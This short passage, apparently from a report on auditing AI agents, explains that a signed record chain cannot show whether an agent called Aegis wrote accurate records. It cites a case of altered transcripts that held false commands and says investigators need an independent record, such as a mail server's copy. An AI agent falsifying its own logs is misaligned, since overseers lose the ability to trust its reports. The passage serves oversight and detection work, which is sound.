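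The chain can't show whether a record was accurate when Aegis wrote it. Signing the altered transcripts from the Hugging Face case would have preserved their false commands. To detect a false entry, an investigator needs a second record from a system the agent doesn't control, such as the mail server's copy of what it sent to Dana.
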